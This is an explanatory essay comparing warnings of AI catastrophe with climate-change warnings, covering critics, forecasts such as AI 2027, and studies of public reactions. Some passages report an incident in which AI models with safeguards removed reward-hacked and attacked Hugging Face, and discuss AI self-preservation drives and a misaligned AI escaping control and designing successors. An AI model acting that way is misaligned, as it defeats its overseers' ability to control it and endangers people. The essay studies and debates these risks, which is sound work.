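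Some critics objected to the warning without attacking the person who gave it. The AI researcher Gary Marcus is sure that AI will not wipe out humanity by 2030, but in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) he defended Coxon against false stories about his career and valued his account of what people inside the companies think. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, complained that Hubinger's 10% estimate implied an expertise that nobody has. In The Observation Deck's *The contagion of fear* (2026), the engineer Bryan Cantrill recalled once causing a panic among students by announcing a computer virus that did not exist. The comparison with Hubinger leaves out that Cantrill knew his own alarm was false, whereas Hubinger believes his.

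### Did he say what to do?

Forlini (2026) made a different complaint in her *Fortune* commentary, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*. She wrote that Coxon had failed to answer the most essential question, which a friend who covers the arts had asked her: what are people supposed to do about the threat? Forlini noted that Coxon proposed no legislation, named no project to shut down or leader who should resign, and gave no documents to support his account. She concluded that he was more likely to create anxiety than change.

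Kim Witte's model of fear appeals would predict something close to this when a threat comes with no remedy. But Coxon did mention a remedy. In his sixth post, which paddo quotes, he wrote that a solution "may require costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". In his fifth, he objected to private companies making such a decision by themselves. He also appealed to other researchers, as Forlini acknowledges. He argued against fatalism by asking these former colleagues whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or use the moment to demand different conditions.

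So the headline is too strong, though Forlini's friend would still have had no answer. Governments can impose a temporary ban and researchers can refuse to work, but Coxon didn't tell an arts reporter which bill to support, whom to write to or which group to join. In Witte's terms, he suggested an action that might work but gave most of his 150 million viewers nothing to do themselves. Within days, other people were urging readers to call their legislators.

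His critics also disagreed about what the vagueness would lead to. Forlini expected it to cause anxiety but little change. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, whom she quotes in support, accused Coxon of "fomenting fear" that would lead to "terrible policy". Lorenz worries that frightened people will act, and act badly, which is nearly the opposite of Michael Mann's worry about the climate.

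### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September, four days after the resignation, Amodei published an essay calling on AI companies to slow the pace at which they improve their models. "Pacing", as Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, defined it, did not mean halting training or technical progress. Companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders would check. He proposed three steps:

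1. Each leading company gives a team of independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

The next day Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". The essay gives two reasons, other than the post, for why it was written. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the models that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a badly aligned group of AI agents might do. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet.

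Amodei's slogan was also older than Coxon's post. DW11 (2026) reported at the time, in *DW11's Shortform*, that more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter in July asking the American government to help develop the tools "to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. Some of Anthropic's founders were among them. Coxon may have led Amodei to publish sooner, or changed how he put things. Only people at Anthropic could know whether the essay would have appeared that weekend without him.

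Coxon had also raised the possibility of a ban and doubted that private companies should decide, while Amodei wanted to keep building, but more slowly. The only step Amodei could take alone left Anthropic to set its own pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably, and asks whether an industry should be allowed to police itself.

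Amodei went further in a second essay in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists the principles Amodei now wanted in law, including outside testing and a speed limit to stop AI from taking over its own development entirely. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He wrote that the size of the risk depends on what people choose to do. Yudkowsky makes the same point when he objects to p(doom), but he concludes that companies should stop building AI, while Amodei concludes that they should build it carefully.

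### The bill, the polls and the public

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar sponsored the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would forbid companies to develop superintelligence, pause advanced AI development and direct the government to seek international agreements. News reports often mentioned the bill alongside Coxon, but he can't have been the reason for it. On 10 September, Newton wrote that it had been announced "earlier this month". Other reports that week said Sanders was still preparing to introduce it, but paddo and Lichtenberg agree that he had already been working on it. The post may have drawn more attention to the bill, but nobody has shown that it won any votes.

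Other responses are easier or harder to connect with Coxon:

| Response | Connection with the post |
|---|---|
| Hubinger, Marks and Benton speak out | Direct, since they were replying to it |
| Senator Ted Cruz calls the risk "scary as hell" | Direct, but a remark rather than a policy |
| A former British Treasury minister calls for a treaty on superintelligence | Probable, since it came within about two days and Lichtenberg counts it as a response |
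| Senator Josh Hawley opens an investigation | Doubtful. It came two days later but concerned the attack on Hugging Face |
| Paul Christiano, who warned that same week of losing control of AI, joins OpenAI's board | None shown, and companies rarely arrange such appointments overnight |

Coxon's effect on public opinion is even harder to establish. By November, Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026), who think any fear of imminent extinction is baseless, were describing a deluge of dire warnings that had begun with his resignation. Their paper, *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, cites a Politico poll as a sign that the public was now grappling with the subject. But one poll taken afterwards can't show that he changed anyone's mind. That would require polls asking the same question shortly before and shortly after 8 September. The surveys Lichtenberg cites are about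 data centres, and they show that hostility to the industry was growing months before Coxon spoke.

There is even less evidence of what people did. By 13 September Coxon's first post had 790,000 likes and 164,000 reposts, so fewer than one view in 200 led to a like and about one in 1,000 to a repost. Those figures don't measure how many people called a legislator, gave money or joined a campaign group. Groups that campaign for a pause could compare their weekly donations and sign-ups before and after the post, but even a sharp rise would be hard to attribute to Coxon alone, because Amodei's essay came out four days later and the attack on Hugging Face was still in the news.

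## Which criticisms of AI warnings repeat the climate dispute?

On 21 September 2026, thirteen days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Donald Trump treated warnings about AI and the climate as the same mistake. He wrote that the people who used to say "We'll all be dead in twelve years because of Global Warming" were now saying that AI would kill everyone (Raw Story, *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings*, 2026). *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that he had already put both on a list of "hoaxes" that also included his impeachments.

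Critics of AI warnings make at least five complaints that people have also made about climate warnings. Many of the critics differ between the two debates, however. Hattiangadi and colleagues, for example, think fears of an AI apocalypse are baseless but call climate change an existential risk. A complaint can also be fair in one debate and unfair in the other, because the evidence and the critics' aims differ.

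### "The danger is overstated"

In November 2026 Hattiangadi and colleagues wrote that any rational estimate of p(doom) should be "minuscule". They argue that a high estimate makes sense only if companies are about to build AGI. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others expect AI to take over AI research completely by 2028 and then improve very quickly. Hattiangadi and colleagues reply that nobody can say which steps lead from there to AGI, and that a shortage of data, hardware or ideas could stop progress at any of them. They add that people don't know how to build a machine more intelligent than themselves, so they have no reason to think their machines will work it out.

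Hattiangadi and colleagues are also unimpressed by the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had trained its models to be persistent, removed many safeguards and left them running for weeks on hacking exercises, some of which seemed impossible. The models then engaged in reward hacking, which means completing a task in a way the designers didn't intend. Robot vacuum cleaners do this too. Hattiangadi and colleagues think it is misleading to say that the models "went rogue", because a model has no intentions and OpenAI was responsible for what happened.

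They are right about OpenAI's responsibility, but a machine doesn't need intentions to do harm, any more than a virus does. The larger problem is that they infer "the danger is minuscule" from "nobody knows how to build AGI". If nobody knows how to build it, nobody can promise that it is near, but nobody can rule that out either. Most of the argument is also about timing, and people would still have to control AGI if it arrived in 2050 instead of 2028.

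There is some evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recently estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Faster research makes "minuscule" harder to defend, though it may still run into one of the obstacles Hattiangadi and colleagues describe.

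Climate writers face the same accusation. *A Critique of the Apocalyptic Climate Narrative* (Curry and DeAngelo, 2025) addressed it to investors and company directors. The main difference is that people can usually check claims about the climate. When scientists reviewed David Wallace-Wells's magazine story, they compared it with satellite records, crop trials and IPCC assessments, which represent a broad scientific consensus. AI researchers have no equivalent body of agreed findings about catastrophe.

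*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with professional or graduate experience of machine learning and found them divided. Of these, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. At least 20% therefore held both views (43 + 77 − 100), which are compatible because a danger can be exaggerated and still deserve attention. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57 among safety researchers, 3.27 among academics and 3.57 among people in industry.

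Field found two clusters of opinion among experts. Some see AI as a tool that people can always switch off, while others expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. The experts who worried least also knew least about AI safety theory. About 63% of the whole sample had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Field concludes that safety researchers should explain their concepts better. But people who believe a theory can know its terms better than sceptics do even if the theory is false, and people who already fear AI are more likely to read about AI safety theory.

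The survey is also small and dated. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme, and AI has advanced a great deal since. It is good evidence that experts disagree, but it can't reliably show how many are on each side.

Hattiangadi and colleagues are less strict about claims about the climate than claims about AI. The scientific consensus is that people are warming the planet and that the damage will grow, but it does not include human extinction. Michael Mann tells climate doomers not to expect extinction. If "existential risk" means extinction, Hattiangadi and colleagues are asking AI researchers for a standard of proof that their own claim of existential risk from climate change doesn't meet.

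### "The warning paralyses people"

Mann's complaint that climate doomism persuades people to give up is surprisingly rare in the AI debate. The clearest example is *Notes from the other existential risk*, in which a sympathetic climate campaigner says that constant doomsday messages about the climate produced "a lot of denial and helplessness" and wonders, without offering evidence, whether AI safety advocates are repeating the pattern.

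Mann wants people to campaign for emissions cuts, so he minds when they lose heart. Most opponents of AI warnings fear instead that people will act on them. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that too much regulation could kill the AI industry as it was taking off, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Trump says a slowdown would let China win. These critics have no reason to complain that the public is paralysed, because a paralysed public wouldn't demand regulation.

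A few people do sound like climate doomers when they talk about AI. In 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of three AI companies that it was "not too late to avoid disaster". A writer who quoted the letter in Resilience's *Trump's AI obsession will add immeasurably to extreme heat* (2026) agreed, then wondered "if it isn't already too late". Even so, the writer had vowed never to use AI on purpose and was publishing an article against it.

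In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) argues that AI safety researchers aren't frightening enough. He contrasts the activists of Stop AI, who have chained themselves to OpenAI's gates, with researchers who warn of a possible apocalypse in careful paragraphs and charts. He accepts that the researchers are sincere, but says most people who expected to die next year would be out of their minds with fear, so a calm warning sounds insincere.

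Critics call AI researchers hysterical when they sound alarmed and unconvincing when they stay calm. But calm is weak evidence that people doubt their own warnings. A surgeon can calmly tell a patient that an operation has a one-in-ten chance of killing him, and he will usually believe her. He also expects her to have a plan, though, and AI researchers often say they don't have one.

### "It distracts from present harms"

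Lennard (2026) wrote in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talking about extinction is "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with the harms AI already does, such as pollution from data centres and its use in war. She also found the timing suspicious, because Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk called for a slowdown just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and schools were banning AI from classrooms.

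Bill Gates made a similar complaint about climate warnings in 2025, saying that the "doomsday view" drew attention and money away from health and poverty. His critics replied that cutting emissions quickly also protects the poor. That reply works because carbon dioxide causes both near-term and long-term harm, so each tonne not emitted makes heatwaves slightly milder in ten years and in a hundred.

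The present and future problems of AI often need different remedies. A company could stop its data centres from polluting and still lose control of a superintelligence. Lennard's complaint is more plausible than Gates's because lawmakers could pass a bill on extinction risk that did nothing for people who live beside a data centre.

But some remedies serve both purposes. Sanders wants a moratorium on new data centres as well as a pause in AI development. The obstacle may be social. The audience laughed when Wennerberg asked at a book talk why people who fear extinction and people who oppose data centres have so little to do with each other.

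Survey experiments have found little sign that reading about extinction makes people worry less about present harms. But Lennard's accusation is mainly about executives, who may talk about extinction instead of present harms even if the public stays worried about those harms. To support the accusation, someone could compare the companies' lobbying before and after their warnings to see whether they became less willing to accept rules on pollution or surveillance.

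The accusation also depends on how likely extinction is, even if, like Lennard, we set aside what the executives believe. Talking about a negligible danger wastes time that lawmakers could spend on rivers and schools, but nobody could reasonably call such talk a distraction if AI has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone within a decade.

### "It serves somebody's interests"

Some critics say that AI warnings serve someone's interests, but they disagree about whose. Marc Andreessen argued in 2023 that AI executives wanted regulations that would keep out competitors, and Vance suggested the same in Paris. David Sacks blames a well-funded network that includes former Biden officials. Basu reports that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts also called the alarm of September 2026 a possible "psyop" tied to the election. The technology critic Paris Marx, whom Wennerberg quotes, thinks that apocalyptic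 stories are advertising, because they make the product sound powerful enough to destroy the world.

These theories are hard to reconcile. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) reports that Trump, who is on Sacks's side, asked why AI companies would want regulation that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". If regulation would do that, Andreessen is wrong about the motive.

Anyone who holds the advertising theory also has to explain why technology shares fell. The BBC, quoted in Sinclair's *Good News! AI Dangers are a Hoax, Like Climate Change!* (2026), attributed the fall to investors weighing the effects of a slowdown. Lennard acknowledges the fall but points out that the people who profit from AI will probably also profit from spending on AI safety. A few days of falling share prices don't prove that the warnings were bad for business, and Anthropic went ahead with its stock-market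 listing in November. But executives who wanted only to advertise could have chosen a message that didn't frighten their investors.

In the climate dispute, Mann says that polluters secretly encourage hopelessness, which is hard to show. Amodei and Altman issue their AI warnings under their own names, so there is no doubt about who is speaking, but it is unclear whether they gain from the warnings. A rule that costs every company the same amount hurts small companies most, so Andreessen's suspicion is reasonable. His suspicion would be much less justified if the rule applied only to the largest developers.

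In October 2026 a guest writer on Watts Up With That?, a site that disputes mainstream climate science, blamed much of the alarm about AI on effective altruism (*Much of the AI-will-kill-us-all scare*, 2026). Members of this charity movement try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, and some of its wealthy donors do pay for work on AI risk. Adelstein, who defends the movement, answered a similar charge from Sacks in Fortune (2025). He said that the fact that some rich people agree a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it", and that most of the public's fears are about cheating, bias and jobs, not the risks the billionaires talk about.

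Adelstein is right that someone's motive for giving a warning doesn't determine whether it is true. People who sell smoke alarms profit from the fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger. Readers should trust people with a stake in the matter less when their claims can't be checked, as is often the case with AI companies. This is a good reason to give outsiders access to the companies' models and records.

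### "It is one more failed prophecy"

The computer scientist Ben Recht, who teaches a graduate seminar on forecasting, sees AI warnings as the latest in a series of predictions of doom. *The Doom Franchise* (Recht, 2026) begins with Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb*, which predicted that the world would run out of food in the 1970s, and moves on to *The Limits to Growth*, which used a computer model to predict environmental collapse. Recht then adds climate activists, with whom he has more sympathy, and finally the AI "doomsayers", whom he calls a "millenarian death cult". He says that in each case people took something that was growing exponentially, extended the curve upwards and told everyone to obey or die.

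Climate sceptics make much the same criticism but cite less history. In *Why the AI Merchants of Doom are Dead Wrong*, published on Watts Up With That?, Worrall (2026) complained about articles saying that everyone will die "by 2030, 2027, or insert your year number". *Humanity Has Only A Few More Months To Live* (Issues & Insights, May 2026) mocked the ecologist Guy McPherson for predicting in 2016 that humans would be extinct within ten years. The article called him a crank but listed him with Al Gore and the head of the United Nations, as though their forecasts were similar.

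This is an old trick in the climate debate, and it works best when somebody really has made a bad prediction. Almost two decades ago, some scientists predicted that the Arctic's summer ice would soon vanish, and Gore repeated the prediction. Gavin (2025) explains in *But you said the ice was going to disappear in 10 years!* that other climate scientists never widely accepted it and that events soon disproved it, yet people still bring it up. Forecasts of global temperature have done much better. The writer Noah Smith, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The climate doomsayers promised a hell that never arose*, calls climate models "extremely accurate, even going back to the 1970s".

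We can learn something about forecasters' methods from their past failures, but less about the risk of extinction than it seems. Anyone alive to check a prediction of human extinction will find that it failed, whether the danger was tiny or humanity was lucky. A fairer test is how well the same forecasters have predicted events that people can live through.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known dated forecast in AI. Published in April 2025, it describes month by month how AI might come to automate its own development during 2027. In one of its two endings, an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons; the other is more hopeful. The forecasters later added a note that they had considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but that their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI as likely as not, were somewhat later. The title leaves out that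 distinction, and if 2028 arrives without AGI, opponents will probably quote the title, as they quoted the twelve-year slogan about the climate.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, checked the first year's predictions against events.

| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| An AI would score 85% on a test of fixing software bugs by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
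| OpenAI's annualised revenue would reach $18 billion | It reached about $20 billion |
| The leading AI company would be worth $500 billion by June 2025 | OpenAI was worth that much by October |
| Companies would advertise AI assistants that could order a meal, but few people would use them | Broadly correct |

The forecasters judged that overall progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised that estimate to about 75%. They were assessing their own work, but they published the predictions and the results, so others can check their assessment.

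Their dates have moved in both directions. By early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo expected AI to take over all programming at an AI company in 2029. In April he brought that forward to mid-2028 because programming tools had improved faster than he expected (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). The group's dates got slightly earlier again in August (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

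METR then estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI progress was now 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which put the world five months ahead of the scenario. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher", good enough to replace a company's entire human research staff, will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

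These forecasters moved their dates later when progress disappointed them and earlier when it surprised them, and they gave their reasons. That is closer to how climate scientists update their scenarios than to the suspicious habit of postponing the end of the world each time the date passes. Associated Press' *FACT FOCUS* explains that the climate revision was routine, though Trump presented it as an admission of error. Still, the latest change in the forecasters' dates relies heavily on one estimate. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up at Anthropic were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and at the low end there would be much less speed-up to explain.

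A good record of forecasting revenue and software also doesn't show that AI would kill anyone. Recht is unimpressed by that record for another reason. He calls such scenarios "design documents, not forecasts" because they draw on what engineers and investors say they intend to build, and the companies then spend trillions of dollars building it. This explains well why forecasts about AI's abilities might come true, but it doesn't make those abilities less dangerous. No company has published a plan for its AI to escape control, so that part of the scenario is still a forecast.

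Recht worries that charts and probabilities make a political choice look technical, so that only experts get to take part in it. This is his best argument, and it holds even if the forecasts are accurate. Climate deadlines raised the same worry. Voters can decide whether a private company should be allowed to build a superintelligence without having an opinion on METR's estimate.

Some forecasts are also hard to test because they are probabilities. In November the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave a "maybe 20%" chance that misaligned AI would stop people living normally within a year, by killing or enslaving them or through collateral damage. If life is normal in November 2027, that won't refute him, just as a dry day doesn't refute a 20% chance of rain. People need dozens of such forecasts, preferably about smaller events, to judge whether the probabilities are accurate.

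### A climate campaigner's advice

In August 2026, *Notes from the other existential risk* offered AI safety advocates lessons from the climate movement, to which its writer belongs. The first is to avoid treating the arrival of AGI as a cliff edge, the way climate campaigners treated 1.5°C of warming. She would rather people looked for precautions that make sense under any forecast.

That is sensible advice about dates, but AI may have a point of no return. Warming of 1.6°C is only slightly worse than 1.5°C, whereas an AI that has copied itself out of human control can't be partly recalled. Lifland and colleagues fear a superhuman AI researcher because a misaligned one might design its own successors. Nobody knows where the point of no return is, or whether it exists, so campaigners can warn of it without giving a year.

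Her next lesson concerns adaptation. Gore wrote in 1992 that believing people could adapt to almost anything was "a kind of laziness". He had changed his mind by 2008, but adaptation had already lacked money for years. She cites researchers at GovAI, an AI policy institute, who argue that preventing dangerous AI gets harder as more companies can build it, so societies should also prepare to withstand it. Hospitals can protect themselves against AI-assisted hacking, and governments can watch for new diseases. These measures wouldn't save people from a superintelligence determined to kill them, but they would help with most of the disasters that might come first.

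She also thinks climate campaigners were wrong to write off China. It once resisted binding targets, and it is still the largest emitter, but it now makes over 80% of the world's solar panels. She suspects that American AI companies find talk of a race with China a convenient excuse to avoid rules. China's warnings about AI are ambiguous, however, because fear of a rival's AI can lead to a treaty or to a faster race. In September 2026 its minister of state security wrote that foreign powers could use AI to threaten social order, according to RTL Today.

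Her advice to rely less on fear is more doubtful. She cites a survey by Anthropic in which 64% of people worried about losing jobs and 27% about AI going rogue, and recalls that the loudest applause at a United Nations meeting on AI was for a speaker who talked about children. People will probably listen more to campaigners who start with jobs and children. But climate experiments provide little evidence that fear makes people passive, and people don't always worry most about the greatest dangers. Someone who believes that AI may kill everyone would be hiding their main reason for concern if they talked only about jobs.

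Her last lesson is that AI safety has its crises and ideas but lacks a broad movement. She borrows a theory from the writer Roman Krznaric, who thinks rapid change needs a crisis, a disruptive movement and new ideas all at once. Climate campaigners had floods and plenty of policies but, for a long time, no mass movement. After the attack on Hugging Face, she saw people react with shock, then reply that OpenAI had switched the safeguards off on purpose, and then move on to other news. This is probably her most useful lesson, and the opponents of data centres are the obvious allies for AI safety campaigners, if the two groups can tolerate each other.

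She names three differences that limit the comparison. Billions of people emit carbon dioxide, while a handful of companies and a dozen or two governments control advanced AI, which could make it easier to restrain. But restraint is harder to argue for with AI, because people claim it will cure cancer and nobody claimed that about coal. Climate scientists also spent decades building a consensus, which AI researchers may not have time to do. Control of advanced AI may not stay with so few, since Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman researcher, and perhaps the model itself.

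### Is there an AI version of "every fraction of a degree matters"?

People who fear extinction from AI can't use this slogan as it stands, because extinction can't be partial. They can still try to make it less likely or delay it.

Even a small reduction in the risk of extinction matters because everyone is at stake. With about 8 billion people alive, cutting the chance from 10% to 9% saves 80 million lives on average. But p(doom) can't be measured with an instrument, as temperature can. A campaigner who has worked for a year on a new safety law can't show her supporters that the danger fell by one point, and her opponents can say that it didn't fall at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky's measure of "dignity", which rewards each doubling of the odds of survival, has the same problem.

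Partial success also has different effects on climate change and AI risk. If one country cuts its emissions in half, the planet warms less, even if its neighbours do nothing. If four of the five leading AI companies stop and the fifth carries on, they may only delay the danger by the time it takes the fifth to reach the point where the leader stopped.

Even so, people can measure a delay in months or years, and it may reduce the danger if researchers use it well. If the chance of catastrophe were 40% with superintelligence arriving now, and every five years of preparation halved it, one extra year would lower it to about 35%, and one extra month would lower it by nearly half a percentage point. On those invented figures, every month of preparation would matter, but the delay wouldn't help if companies spent it making AI more powerful in secret.

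The *AI 2027* forecasters have proposed goals of this kind. Wennerberg describes three of their scenarios. Plan D is the present course, Plan A is a slower path in which people build superintelligence around 2040, once they are confident they can control it, and Plan S is to stop. The group prefers Plan A and considers Plan S unrealistic. Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause, or at least slow down a lot, until governments can reach an agreement.

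Wennerberg asks how different Plan A is from Plan D, since both end with people handing control to a machine. The plans differ considerably in whether those people survive, but he has noticed a weakness in "more time" as a slogan. Cutting emissions leads to a climate that most people would like to live in, while Plan A would have people who don't want a superintelligence at all work hard for a later one. They might prefer to campaign for a permanent ban and count any delay along the way as a partial success.

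"Every month matters" would hold up better after a missed deadline than a slogan that names a year. If a superhuman AI researcher appeared in 2027 and people still controlled it, they could slow further development. The message would become false only if people permanently lost control of AI, whereas they can limit further global warming at any temperature.

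## What do warnings of AI catastrophe do to the people who hear them?

Critics expect AI warnings to distract people from present harms or frighten them into supporting bad laws, and a few sympathisers expect people to become discouraged. Researchers have tested the prediction about distraction fairly well. They have also found that most warnings make people more worried about catastrophe, but they have seldom recorded what worried people do next.

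### Does extinction crowd out present harms?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments, run between February and June 2024, with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Except for a control group that read nothing, participants read five news headlines with opening lines about AI causing a catastrophe, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits.

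The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. They did not reliably lower concern about present harms. In February they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms by 0.18 points, perhaps because the control group had read nothing about AI. In June people rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe, whichever headlines they had seen.

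One result did hint at distraction. In May, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for testing many hypotheses, the difference just missed the usual standard for significance (p = 0.051). In the larger June experiment, those who had read about catastrophe rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference well within what chance would produce.

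These experiments are good evidence about readers, but they don't settle whether institutions are distracted. A reader can worry about extinction and biased software at the same time, whereas foundations have limited money and legislatures have limited time for hearings. *Attention on existential risk from AI*, a post on an effective altruism forum, describes the dispute as one about resources as well as attention. Settling the question about institutions would require comparing grants and hearings before and after a prominent warning, such as the company heads' 2023 statement on extinction. The comparison would also have to account for growth in the whole field, since present harms could get a smaller share of a larger budget and still receive more money.

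### Changing people's estimates

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares gave a short talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He then spent about 50 minutes discussing it with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and answering audience questions. Kestin raised counterarguments, for instance that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing.

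Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly permanent and severe rose from 50% to 70%. But people chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%, so the median could move only in large jumps. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people did not change their answer. Newcomers moved most:

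| How much people had heard about the subject | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing beforehand. The newcomer and expert groups are tiny, so 60% of newcomers means nine people and 20% of experts means two. People also reported their earlier knowledge only after the event, so someone who found it eye-opening may have decided that they had known little.

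The audience was unusual too. Its median estimate before the talk was 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers had given to a similar question in 2023. People who attend a talk about a book with that title are probably more open to its argument than most. Only about half of the roughly 180 attendees completed both surveys, and anyone who left early in annoyance would be missing from the results.

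There was no control group either, so nobody can tell how much of the change came from the argument. Some people may have raised their estimates to please the speaker, or because an hour spent thinking about any danger makes it seem more likely. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these problems, but Soares was also reporting on the effect of his own talk.

Even if the whole rise was real, it wasn't a rise in hopelessness. Respondents had to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", so someone could answer 95% and still believe a treaty would work. Agreement that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and few people would want to prioritise a problem they thought nobody could solve.

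Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, came closer to measuring a loss of hope. They mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's opinions, and found little sign that it does. To check that reading could change opinions at all, they gave some people a "Doomsday" packet of extracts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms. One extract compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons but also called for immediate measures to reduce the risk, so it was alarming without being hopeless.

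The 97 people whose answers the researchers kept thought worse of AI's effect on society afterwards and had less faith in safety testing. The evidence for the first change was overwhelming. The results on safety testing were about 37 times as likely if people's views had changed as if they hadn't. People did not noticeably change their minds about whether users or developers are responsible for harm, or about whether AI will replace human workers. The results were inconclusive on loss of human control, which one might expect a doomsday packet to affect most.

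In Kim Witte's terms, losing faith in safety testing is a fall in response efficacy, the belief that a remedy would work. But people answered different questions about testing before and after reading, which could account for some of the fall. Hou and colleagues could have checked this by comparing the Doomsday readers with people who read neutral packets and answered the same questions, but they only compared the Doomsday readers' answers before and after reading. People who lose faith in testing can also conclude that governments should ban superintelligence.

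Warnings of AI catastrophe don't always raise people's estimates of how likely it is. AI Impacts, a research group, ran a poll that its staff called "small and scrappy", in which about 570 people gave a p(doom) before and after reading an argument. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports that people in the first round were much more likely to lower their estimates than to raise them. Some may have been reassured because they had expected a stronger argument. Stories seem to raise concern more reliably. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study of 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia, in which every story about harm from AI raised concern.

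### Fear, hope and support for regulation

In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, compared frightening and hopeful warnings. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three explained that AI might cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One covered only the dangers, one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope.

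The frightening article raised people's sense of danger most. Among its readers, 9% gave extinction risk the highest of seven ratings, compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who gave it the lowest rating was a third of the control group's. The article also raised support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most. All three articles raised support for a federal regulator. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were small enough to be due to chance.

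Readers who felt more afraid supported regulation more, as did those who thought it would be effective. This fits the simpler model from health research, in which fear and perceived efficacy both help. Readers also found the hopeful article more credible, which may explain part of its success. Johanna urges caution about the results because she tested many things without firm hypotheses. The study also used only one article of each kind, so some other difference between the articles could have mattered more than the emotion.

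Her study is the closest yet to a test of doomism in the AI debate, but none of the articles told readers that it was too late. She also measured only opinions and intentions, not behavior. People who read the frightening or the hopeful article said they were more likely to look for information and talk about the risks in the next six months, though these effects were small.

The source of a warning matters as well as its tone. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious played scripts about AI to groups of liberals and conservatives and recorded their reactions. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August groups, the firm replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the attack on Hugging Face. Most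 participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and catastrophe no longer seemed implausible to them.

The firm made other changes to the script at the same time, and focus groups are too small to measure an effect reliably. The July participants supported all six policies the firm proposed, such as compulsory reports of dangerous incidents, whether or not they feared catastrophe. Campaigners may therefore be able to get a law passed without persuading everyone that AI could cause extinction. Some liberals in August doubted that regulation would work, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" That doubt is closer to climate fatalism than fear is, because climate fatalists also doubt that the remedy would work.

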